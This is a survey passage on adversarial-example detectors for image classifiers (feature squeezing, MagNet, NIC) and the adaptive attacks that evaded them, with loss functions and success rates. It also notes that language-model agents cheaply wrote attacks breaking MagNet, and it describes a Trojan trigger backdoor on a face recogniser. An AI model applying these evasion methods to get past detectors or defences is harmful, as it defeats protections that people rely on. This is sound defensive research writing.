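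An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), did include untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Using the median filter alone, it reports detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The false positive rates were 1.73% on MNIST and 20.27% on CIFAR-10. The note attributes the higher CIFAR-10 rate to a weak classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate on clean images. It does not cover adaptive attackers and says that adapting to the detector "appears to be non-trivial".

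Feature squeezing is still a common baseline. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and its accuracy ranged from 88.5% down to about 50%, no better than guessing.

### Images that survive squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, soon tried to adapt attacks to feature squeezing. They first attacked each squeezer separately with the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The median filter posed no difficulty because they could build it into the network and compute gradients through it. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it.

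Colour reduction was harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. He and colleagues ran the search on the network without the rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack succeeded on every image, at an average distance of 3.86 for one-bit MNIST (1.38 without the squeezer) and 0.945 for three-bit CIFAR-10.

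They also tried Gumbel-Softmax, which treats each pixel as a random choice among the permitted colours and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities instead of relying on luck. It also succeeded on every image, but the distortion was high, at 7.49 on one-bit MNIST, partly because its output always uses only the reduced colours. Rounding the original digits to one bit already moves them by 2.57.

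To beat the joint detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and used the gradients of both. They left the colour squeezer out of the gradients but included it when they computed the score, and kept only images that scored below the threshold. The attack again succeeded on every image, with an average distance of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 adversarial images were, by the detector's measure, less suspicious than the clean originals, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

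The CIFAR-10 distance is lower than the 0.945 that He and colleagues needed for colour reduction alone. Adding a second squeezer can hardly have weakened the defence, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed closer examples, and 0.945 overstates how far an attacker must change an image to get past it.

### The designers' reply

Warren He and colleagues had attacked an early version of the MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.3076. In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues ran the same attack code against their newer detector, whose threshold is about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, 44% when the target was the next class and 24% when the target was the least likely class. It took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times longer than the ordinary attack.

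They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, and many of the resulting digits look obviously wrong. When they clipped the changes to at most 0.3 per pixel, a common limit on MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

The objection is fair, but those last three numbers are weak evidence of robustness. The attack minimised L2 distance, and the largest change in each successful untargeted image averaged 0.79. Cutting those changes to 0.3 will usually make the attack fail. An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start, as projected gradient descent does. The attack also still had no gradient for the colour squeezer, so it could meet the much stricter threshold only by chance.

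Xu and colleagues then randomised the detector by drawing the one-bit filter's cutoff from a normal distribution around 0.5. With no limit on the changes, the success rates dropped to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them again to 47%, 35% and 29%. The 29% is higher than the 24% that the simpler attack achieved against the fixed detector, though the changes were larger.

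The paper concedes that feature squeezing "is not immune to adversarial adaptation" and offers no guarantee. It claims high detection rates only for the attacks it tested. By Tramèr's equivalence, claiming them for every change within a budget would also imply a robust classifier. In a conference talk, also titled *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) went further, concluding that the method gives defenders an advantage in the arms race with adaptive attackers.

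### Turning up the strength of ordinary attacks

An attacker may not need to know about the detector. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked the final MNIST and CIFAR-10 detectors, with the same classifiers and thresholds, using standard attacks that ignore the squeezers. They mainly raised κ, the lead in score over the other classes that the Carlini-Wagner attack aims to give the wrong class, above the 10 that Xu and colleagues had used. A larger lead puts the image deeper inside the wrong class's region, and squeezing doesn't bring it back out.

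Sharma and Chen also tested EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as the squared L2 distance. They ran each attack on 100 images, searching for the constant c in nine rounds of 1,000 steps each. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | Carlini-Wagner, least likely label | EAD, any wrong label | EAD, least likely label |
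|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 7% |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 24% | 80% | 78% |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 91% | 95% | 93% |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 6% | 78% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 row for κ = 10 matters most because it uses the same attack strength as the original tests. The Carlini-Wagner attack never got past the detector when it had to produce a chosen label, but it succeeded 32% of the time when any wrong label would do, at an average L2 distance of only 0.274. The final paper tested Carlini-Wagner attacks only with chosen labels, which partly explains its near-perfect detection rates for them.

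At higher values of κ, untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples had an average L2 distance of 1.42 on CIFAR-10 (κ = 50) and 3.59 on MNIST (κ = 40). Sharma and Chen describe the EAD images as having minimal visual distortion. They also raised the budget of the basic iterative method until its untargeted attacks always succeeded. This required changes of about 0.07 per pixel on CIFAR-10, which are hard to see, but 0.9 on MNIST, which are very obvious.

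### All three squeezers at once

He and colleagues had not attacked non-local means, and Xu and colleagues limited their own adaptive test to MNIST because they had no version of that filter that would work inside the attack. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, filled this gap while testing a detector of their own. Their attack minimises

cross-entropy(h(x′), t) + Σᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(Fᵢ(x′))‖₁

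where h gives the class probabilities, t is the target label and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the three squeezers. The first term pushes the image towards the wrong label, and the second lowers the disagreements that the detector measures. For the squeezers that block gradients, the attack applies the real filter when it computes predictions but treats the filter as doing nothing when it computes gradients. This gives the search an approximate direction where He and colleagues had relied on random restarts.

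At a false positive rate of 10%, feature squeezing caught 73.7% of attacks on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. Against the new attack, it caught at most 0.2% on ImageNet and 2.1% on CIFAR-10, while rejecting images at random would catch 10%. The budget was 0.1 per pixel, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this size are often noticeable. At a budget of 0.03, they report results only for attackers who ignore the detector, and even then it caught 33.6% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet.

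The squeezers still force an attacker to make larger changes to the image. In He and colleagues' tests, beating the joint detector took about 3.4 times the L2 distance of an ordinary attack on MNIST and 2.8 times on CIFAR-10. The average distance on MNIST was 4.76, well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought a person would begin to notice something wrong, although He and colleagues call the changes very small. On CIFAR-10 the larger changes are still invisible, so the extra distance offers little protection.

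### Do several weak detectors make a strong one?

Feature squeezing combines squeezers that are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels, and the median filter removes large changes to a few. Warren He and colleagues chose it as one of three tests of whether combining weak defences produces a strong one. Their second test was a set of MNIST classifiers by Abbasi and Gagné, with one generalist trained on all ten digits and twenty specialists that each cover only some of them. Disagreement among the classifiers is a sign of attack. For every original image they tried, He and colleagues found an altered version that the generalist and every relevant specialist classified as the same wrong digit. The average distance from the original was 2.50, 81% more than was needed to fool a single classifier.

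For the third test, He and colleagues combined three detectors that were not designed to work together: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' network on inner activations, and Feinman and colleagues' density score. The combined system rejects an image if any of them flags it. They replaced D in Carlini and Wagner's function G with the largest of the three detectors' outputs and attacked G as before. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three, a change to the image that is still invisible.

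He and colleagues suggest that transferability is one reason for this. Images built to evade Gong and colleagues' detector also evaded the density score 96% of the time, and those built against Metzen and colleagues' did so 92% of the time, so the density score added almost nothing. Images built to evade the density score got past the other two detectors only 21% and 18% of the time. But an attacker who optimises against all three together doesn't need transfer. Combining detectors helps against such an attacker only if evading one makes it harder to evade the others, and here it evidently didn't make it much harder.

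Results from three small combinations of defences don't rule out that a large one could work. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue that many diverse weak defences can be strong together. They built systems from as many as 72 classifiers, each trained on images transformed in a different way. When the attacker knew everything, the system's error rate was mostly 10% to 20% below that of an undefended classifier. However, that test used only the fast gradient sign method, which is too weak an attack to show whether large combinations work.

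*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) combines four detectors, using a mathematical rule to weight them. In its hardest adaptive test on CIFAR-10, the individual detectors had AUCs between 26% and 36%. The combination reached 54.6%, which is clearly better than any of them alone but barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't present the method as a solution to adaptive attacks.

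## MagNet: rejecting inputs that an autoencoder cannot reproduce

Like feature squeezing, MagNet compares each image with a processed copy, but it makes the copy with autoencoders, neural networks trained to reproduce clean images, instead of fixed filters. It rejects an image that the autoencoders reproduce badly. If the image passes, the classifier labels a copy instead of the original, because copying may undo a small adversarial change.

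### Autoencoders and the surface of natural images

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder e turns the image x into a list of intermediate numbers, and a decoder d turns those numbers back into an image, so the output is ae(x) = d(e(x)). Training minimises the mean squared difference between input and output. An unrestricted network could pass every image through unchanged, so designers usually make the intermediate list shorter than the image, or add noise to the input and train the network to remove it. The network then has to rely on regularities in its training images, and it should do worse on images that lack them.

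This fits Meng and Chen's geometric argument that natural images occupy a thin surface and adversarial examples lie off it. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, but most ways of changing them produce noise rather than another natural image. The intrinsic dimension of natural images is the number of independent ways in which they vary. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate it at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 numbers at the size they used.

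They also call the surface hypothesis controversial. Estimates of the surface's dimension depend on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight methods to MNIST pictures of the digit 1. Seven give values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gives 85. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that several separate surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one for each class, fit most image collections better than a single surface.

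MagNet could work under any of these accounts if an autoencoder's error measures distance from natural images, but this assumption is less well supported. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reproduce inputs far from all normal data. For example, a linear autoencoder learns a flat plane through the data and reproduces every point on that plane, however far the point is from any training example.

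Meng and Chen's autoencoders also compress very little. One of the two MNIST networks reduces 784 pixel values to 588 numbers, and the other expands them to 2,352. The CIFAR-10 network uses 3,072 intermediate numbers, as many as the image has, and relies on noise during training to prevent plain copying. All of these are far larger than the dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated, so an accurate copy is only weak evidence that an image is natural.

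### Two kinds of detector and a reformer

The first kind of detector measures the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

On MNIST, Meng and Chen use both the L1 and L2 distances. L2 gives more weight to large differences in a few pixels. Training the detectors requires no adversarial examples, which should help MagNet handle attacks that its designers never tried.

A small adversarial change may add little to the reconstruction error but still affect the classifier's output. The second kind of detector therefore compares the classifier's probabilities for the image, P = f(x), with those for its copy, Q = f(ae(x)). This is close to feature squeezing, with the autoencoder as the squeezer. Instead of the L1 distance, Meng and Chen use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

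JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

Here KL(P ‖ M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) measures how far P departs from the average M. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical.

When the classifier is very confident, even a large change in the logits barely affects the divergence. Suppose there are only two classes and the wrong one leads by 20 logits on an adversarial image but by only 6 on the autoencoder's copy. The wrong class's probability falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.998, and the divergence is about 0.0009. Meng and Chen therefore divide all logits by a temperature T before computing the probabilities. At T = 10 the leads become 2 and 0.6, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.65, and the divergence rises to about 0.04. Lower temperatures work better on adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with low confidence, and higher temperatures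 work better on those it mislabels with high confidence, so the CIFAR-10 version has one detector at T = 10 and another at T = 40.

Meng and Chen set the detection thresholds using only clean images, allowing each MNIST detector a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.5% for the reconstruction detector and 1% for the divergence detectors. These limits are much stricter than the 5% that Xu and colleagues allowed for feature squeezing.

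MagNet rejects an image if any detector flags it. Otherwise, an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs the image, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. The reformer is meant for adversarial examples that are too close to the surface where normal images lie for the detectors to catch. Ideally, it moves them onto that surface, where the classifier is reliable, and leaves clean images almost unchanged.

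### Results against attackers who ignore MagNet

Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an adversarial example if it either rejects the image or labels it correctly. They tried ten attacks, all untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. On MNIST, MagNet's accuracy was above 99% for nine of the ten. On CIFAR-10 it was above 90% for six of the ten and never below 76%. Adding MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

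The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because six of the ten attacks were very weak. They left the undefended classifier between 72% and 97% accurate. Four of them changed each pixel by at most 0.005 or 0.01, but a common limit on MNIST is 0.3. The other four attacks are more informative:

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
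| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

Meng and Chen also varied κ, the margin by which the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack makes the wrong class outscore the others. The reformer corrected most examples at low κ, and the detectors caught most of them at high κ. Both worked less well in between, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped there, but it stayed above 80% for every κ up to 100.

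Meng and Chen tested MagNet against an attacker who knows the reformer. They ran the ordinary attack on the reformer and classifier as one combined network, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero. They had expected this, because the combined network is itself an imperfect classifier and so must have adversarial examples of its own.

### Eight autoencoders and a random draw

Their remedy was to train many autoencoders and pick one at random when an image arrives, so that the attacker doesn't know which one to attack. This only helps if an image that fools one autoencoder usually fails against the others. To make them differ, Meng and Chen trained n autoencoders together with the loss

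L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), a(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and a(x) is the average of all n outputs. The first sum rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards outputs that differ from the average.

The formula encourages less diversity than it seems to. The first sum already contains the second, because the total squared error of several guesses equals n times the squared error of their average plus their total squared spread around it. The loss can therefore be rewritten as

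L(x) = n · MSE(x, a(x)) + (1 − α) Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), a(x))

Meng and Chen set α to 0.2, so the loss still penalises every difference between the autoencoders, only 20% less than ordinary training would. The loss also depends only on how their reconstructions look, whereas the defence needs autoencoders that fail on different adversarial examples.

The MagNet paper tested choosing an autoencoder at random, using eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. Images made to fool MagNet with one autoencoder almost always succeeded when it used that one, but it classified between 90% and 94% of them correctly when it used any of the other seven. When it chose at random among all eight, accuracy was between 80% and 82%.

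That figure follows almost entirely from the design of the test. The attacker optimised against a single autoencoder rather than several at once, so the defender picked a different one seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. Meng and Chen also removed the detectors, because the standard attack handles only one network, and set κ to 0, because high-confidence examples would have been unfair to a MagNet without detectors. An example made with κ = 0 only just crosses into the wrong class, so a small difference between two reformers can push it back.

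### The comparison with secret keys

Meng and Chen compare the random choice to a cryptographic key. A cipher is secure when the attacker can do no better than try every key and there are too many keys to try. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, whereas a choice among eight autoencoders provides three bits. A defender could train more autoencoders, but that alone doesn't help if an attacker has a better method than brute force. An attack on a similar autoencoder may well work on the real one, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is as useless as any other wrong key.

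Carlini and colleagues note that even when a random defence has exponentially many possible random choices, an attacker can often find an image that works for a moderate number of them and will then work for new ones too.

Because MagNet can draw a new autoencoder for every image, an attacker can also keep submitting the same image in the hope that MagNet draws one that the image fools. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the Nag Factor. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. If an image fools only one of MagNet's eight autoencoders, MagNet has a 12.5% chance of drawing that autoencoder on each attempt, and a 74% chance of drawing it at least once in ten attempts. Meng and Chen also suggest choosing one autoencoder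 per session, which would stop repeated submissions from helping the attacker within a session.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) took the analogy with keys more literally in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, designing a defence around a secret block. They assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the classifier's output for any input, but has no direct access to the block. They do not address an attacker who knows everything.

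### Thirty-two copies of the defence

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) kept to Meng and Chen's grey-box setting, so their attacker did not have the defender's trained autoencoders. They trained their own 32 autoencoders, looked for images that fooled all of them, and tested those images on a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders.

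The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

The first term keeps the change small, and the other two add up the attacker's failures across the local copies:

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Rⱼ is a local reformer and Z gives the classifier's logits, so ℓ_c is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss for target class t, summed over all the reformers. Dⱼ is a local detector's score and τⱼ its threshold, so ℓ_d reaches zero once every local detector accepts the image. A binary search sets c and d together.

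Carlini and Wagner added two safety margins to help the images transfer. They set κ to 1 instead of 0 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, with a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. For each of the first 1,000 test images, they picked a random wrong label as the target and ran 10,000 gradient steps.

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distance, no defence | Mean L2 distance, MagNet |
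|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attacker had to change images 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner give the increase as about 30% in their conclusion, which is lower than their own figures imply. The changes were still small, well below those needed to beat the dropout detector. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the other settings, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller changes.

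Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker can't predict which autoencoder the defender will use and can't feasibly fool all the candidates. The first assumption held throughout this attack, but the second failed because the autoencoders were too alike. They learned the same task from the same images, and they all pass their copies to the same classifier. An image that fools 32 of them probably exploits something they share with the defender's autoencoders, so the attacker can succeed with a large enough sample of similar networks, without access to the defender's.

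In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked up to 64 ImageNet classifiers jointly and tested the images on classifiers they had left out. Each doubling of the number of classifiers attacked raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. The pattern also held for defences that clean up images before classification, as MagNet's reformer does. Against one such denoiser, attacking many classifiers raised the success rate by more than 70%, although none of those classifiers included a copy of the defence.

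Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who claims security against an attacker who doesn't know the defence's parameters should test with adversarial examples made on a local copy of the defence, because such an attacker can do better than transferring examples from an undefended classifier.

### An L1 attack that ignores MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attack left open whether MagNet could stop attackers who didn't know about it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this with EAD, the attack that Sharma and Chen used against feature squeezing. After each gradient step, EAD restores any pixel value that differs from the original by no more than β, the weight on its L1 penalty, and shrinks larger changes by β. This concentrates the final change in the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

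Lu and colleagues generated their adversarial examples against the undefended classifier, counted any wrong label as a success and tried a range of values for κ. On MNIST, up to 90% of the EAD examples got past MagNet, compared with 10% for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 80% and 52%. The highest success rates on both datasets came at a moderate κ of 15, in the range where neither the reformer nor the detectors work well.

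There were signs of this weakness in Meng and Chen's own results. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, which also concentrates its changes in a few pixels, was the most successful of the ten they tested on MNIST and the second most successful on CIFAR-10.

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original performance, even with Meng's help in training it, so their version may have been weaker than the one Meng and Chen tested. It is also unclear how large their changes to the images were, because several of the average L1 distances they report are smaller than the matching L2 distances, which is mathematically impossible unless they scaled the two differently. They describe the altered images as visually similar to the originals.

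Strengthening MagNet helped only partly. Adding two divergence detectors on MNIST cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56%, but also lowered accuracy on clean digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. Lu and colleagues also increased the number of filters in each hidden layer of the autoencoders from 3 to 256. This improved the defence against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but EAD's best success rate rose to 94% on both datasets. A larger autoencoder copies its input more accurately, which may include the adversarial changes.

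MagNet still serves as a baseline for new detectors, including in Kaul and colleagues' 2026 tests, but breaking it no longer takes a specialist. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of published defences and had them write attacks. Five of the six agents reduced the accuracy of one MagNet reimplementation from 71.1% to 0.4% or less. Attacking a defence cost between about $0.50 and $4, depending on the language model. The benchmark may use simplified or poorly tuned versions of the defences, so its designers warn against treating any single result as a definitive break.

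## NIC: checking whether a network's layers behave as they do on clean data

Feature squeezing and MagNet both compare an image with a processed copy of itself. *NIC*, short for neural-network invariant checking (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019), instead learns how the classifier's layers behave on clean images and rejects any image that makes them behave differently.

In programming, an invariant is a condition that should hold whenever a program runs correctly. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers might check that its input is not negative and that the call came from a permitted line of the program. Such checks can catch an attack without a description of how it works. Nobody can write exact rules of this kind for a neural network's activations, so NIC's invariants are statistical models of clean data. Like MagNet, NIC is trained without adversarial examples.

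### Which units are active, and how strongly

Each layer of a typical image classifier multiplies the previous layer's activations by a set of weights and replaces negative results with zero. A unit counts as active if its output isn't zero. Ma and colleagues studied eleven attacks and concluded that they mostly work through two channels. An attack through the provenance channel changes which units in one layer activate which units in the next. An attack through the value channel gives a layer's units unusual activation values.

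Ma and colleagues illustrated this in their conference slides with made-up activations for two layers of four units:

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Clean 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Altered 1, provenance attack | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |
| Altered 1, value attack | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |

In the provenance attack, layer 1's activations resemble those of a clean 1, and layer 2's resemble those of a clean 0. Each layer looks normal on its own, so a detector that examined them separately would miss the strange combination. In the value attack, both layers have weak, even activations unlike those of either digit.

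Attacks that change many pixels slightly tend to disturb the values in the first few layers, where most units are active for any image. Attacks that change a few pixels drastically tend to disturb provenance. Attacks that minimise L2 distance may do either or both.

### Building the detector

NIC leaves the classifier unchanged and adds several sets of models to it:

1. **Value models.** The defender runs clean training images through the classifier, records the activations in each layer, and fits one model per layer to them.
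2. **Small classifiers.** For each layer, the defender freezes the network up to that point and attaches a new output layer, which turns the activations into a probability for each class. Only the new output layer needs training.
3. **Provenance models.** The defender runs the clean images through the small classifiers, joins the probabilities from each pair of neighbouring layers into one list, and fits a model to those lists.
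4. **Joint verdict.** When a new image arrives, every value model and provenance model gives it a score. A final model, which the defender also fits to clean data, accepts or rejects the image on the basis of all the scores.

The small classifiers save computation. One layer in Ma and colleagues' experiments had 802,816 units, so modelling it and a neighbour of the same size directly would involve about 1.6 million numbers per image. With ten classes, two small classifiers reduce this to 20.

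As a result, the provenance models track how the network's provisional answer changes from one layer to the next, rather than tracking individual units. Ma and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might detect fur and beaks, and the next might detect four legs or two wings. On clean images, "bat" may well turn into "bird" between these layers, because both animals have two wings, but "dog" should hardly ever turn into "bird". This method loses some information, so an attack could activate an unusual set of units without changing the provisional answers, and the value models would then have to catch it.

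*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) states that, for a classifier with R hidden layers, NIC needs 2R − 1 value and provenance models, plus the final model. For ten hidden layers, that is 20 models in addition to the small classifiers.

### Drawing a boundary around clean data

All of these models are one-class support vector machines. An ordinary support vector machine learns a boundary between two labelled groups. A one-class version has examples of only one group, here the clean images, so it draws a boundary around them and treats everything outside as suspicious. Ma and colleagues used a radial basis function kernel, for which the standard score of a point z is

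s(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp( −γ ‖z − zᵢ‖² ) − ρ

The zᵢ are training points and the αᵢ are their weights, many of which become zero during training. The setting γ (gamma) controls how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance, and ρ (rho) is the cutoff. A point with a negative score lies outside the boundary. Another setting, ν (nu), lets some training points fall outside, up to a maximum share, so that a few odd images don't stretch the boundary too far.

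The sum resembles Feinman and colleagues' density score, which used only the last hidden layer and only images with the same label. NIC covers every layer, and its models describe clean images of all classes together. Ma and colleagues also changed the models' output from a yes or no to a probability, which gives the final model more information to combine.

The choice of kernel made a large difference. On one MNIST classifier, the radial kernel caught every attack, a polynomial kernel caught 79% to 99% depending on the attack, and a linear kernel caught 8% to 93%. A simpler method based on the five nearest neighbours caught at most 26%. Ma and colleagues give no false positive rates for this comparison, so some of the gap may reflect how tight each method's boundary was.

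### Results against attackers unaware of NIC

Ma and colleagues used 13 classifiers and made 100 adversarial examples for each combination of attack and classifier that they tested. For gradient-based attacks, they copied the settings from the feature squeezing experiments.

| Dataset | Attacks | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All gradient attacks tested | 100% | 2.5% to 3.8% |
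| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity attacks | 100% | 3.8% and 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91% and 93% | 3.8% and 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Nearly 100% | 3.8% and 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L0 and JSMA | At least 92% | 3.8% and 4.2% |
| ImageNet | All gradient attacks tested | Mostly over 90% | 7.2% to 14.6% |

These rates are high and unusually even across attacks, and Ma and colleagues found NIC more consistent than the detectors they compared it with. But its 14.6% false positive rate on ImageNet is a problem, since it means rejecting about one clean photograph in seven. On CIFAR-10, detection rates were lowest for DeepFool. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DeepFool's smaller changes, which are enough because any wrong label counts as success. They tested the Carlini-Wagner attacks only with chosen target labels, as Xu and colleagues had done for feature squeezing. Each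 test used 100 examples, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

They also tested changes that imitate real-world conditions, with no limit on their size:

- The dirt attack adds small black rectangles, like specks on a camera lens.
- The lighting attack makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
- The rectangle attack places one small patch on the image, as if something had partly covered the lens.
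- The Trojan attack adds a patch that acts as a trigger. The attacker has previously retrained part of the network to give a chosen label whenever the patch appears.

NIC caught all of these examples, with a false positive rate under 4% on MNIST and on a collection of face photographs, and under 16% on ImageNet. But such changes are usually obvious to a person, and the Trojan attack requires access to the classifier before anyone uses it, to tamper with it. These results are little evidence of how well NIC detects small, carefully optimised changes.

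The Trojan attack illustrates a provenance violation well. Ma and colleagues applied it to a face recogniser with 2,622 labels, where adding a trigger to a photograph makes the network identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. For a photograph of Mark Pellegrino with the trigger added, the small classifier at layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 87%, while the one at layer 18 gave Buckley 93%. On clean photographs, the two layers normally agree.

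Ma and colleagues also tested each kind of model alone. On ImageNet, value models caught 99% of fast gradient examples but at most 29% of Carlini-Wagner L0 examples. Provenance models caught 30% of the fast gradient examples and all of the Carlini-Wagner L0 ones. NIC therefore needs both, but combining them also adds up their false alarms. In this test, the value models wrongly rejected 1.4% of clean images, the provenance models 5.8%, and NIC as a whole 7.2%. The 7.2% figure may be too low, because the main results give 13.8% for Inceptionv3, the classifier Ma and colleagues name for this test.

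NIC increased the time needed to process an image by less than 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by less than 30% on ImageNet. It can reuse the classifier's own activations and run many of its checks in parallel. Ma and colleagues don't report training times, but they argue that many small models are easier to train than one large autoencoder like MagNet's.

### The designers' own adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues aimed to make attacks on NIC take much more effort, not to rule them out. They trained several versions of the detector, each transforming the activations differently before fitting its models. A typical transformation scales the activations at random and then rounds them, which leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. In the adaptive test, NIC took a majority vote of three versions.

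The attacker in this test has perfect knowledge, including of the training data. The attack is an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, with extra terms that Ma and colleagues describe in words. In symbols, and leaving out any weights, these are

Σₗ ‖aₗ(x′) − aₗ(x)‖₂ + Σₗ ‖Dₗ(x′) − Dₗ(x)‖₂

aₗ stands for the activations of hidden layer l and Dₗ for the probabilities from its small classifier. The extra terms keep both close to their values for the original image. Because of the rounding, the attack first uses a random search to find an adversarial image that the detector misses before it starts to optimise.

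The attack's success depended on the range allowed for its balancing constant, c. When Ma and colleagues kept c between 0.001 and 1,000,000, the attack never succeeded, and they concluded that NIC is robust to attacks of normal strength. When they removed this limit, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance was 3.98 on MNIST and 2.76 on CIFAR-10.

The second result is the one that matters for security, because the attacker sets the range of c and can widen it if the search fails. Limiting how much the image can change would have been a fair restriction, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeds under such a limit.

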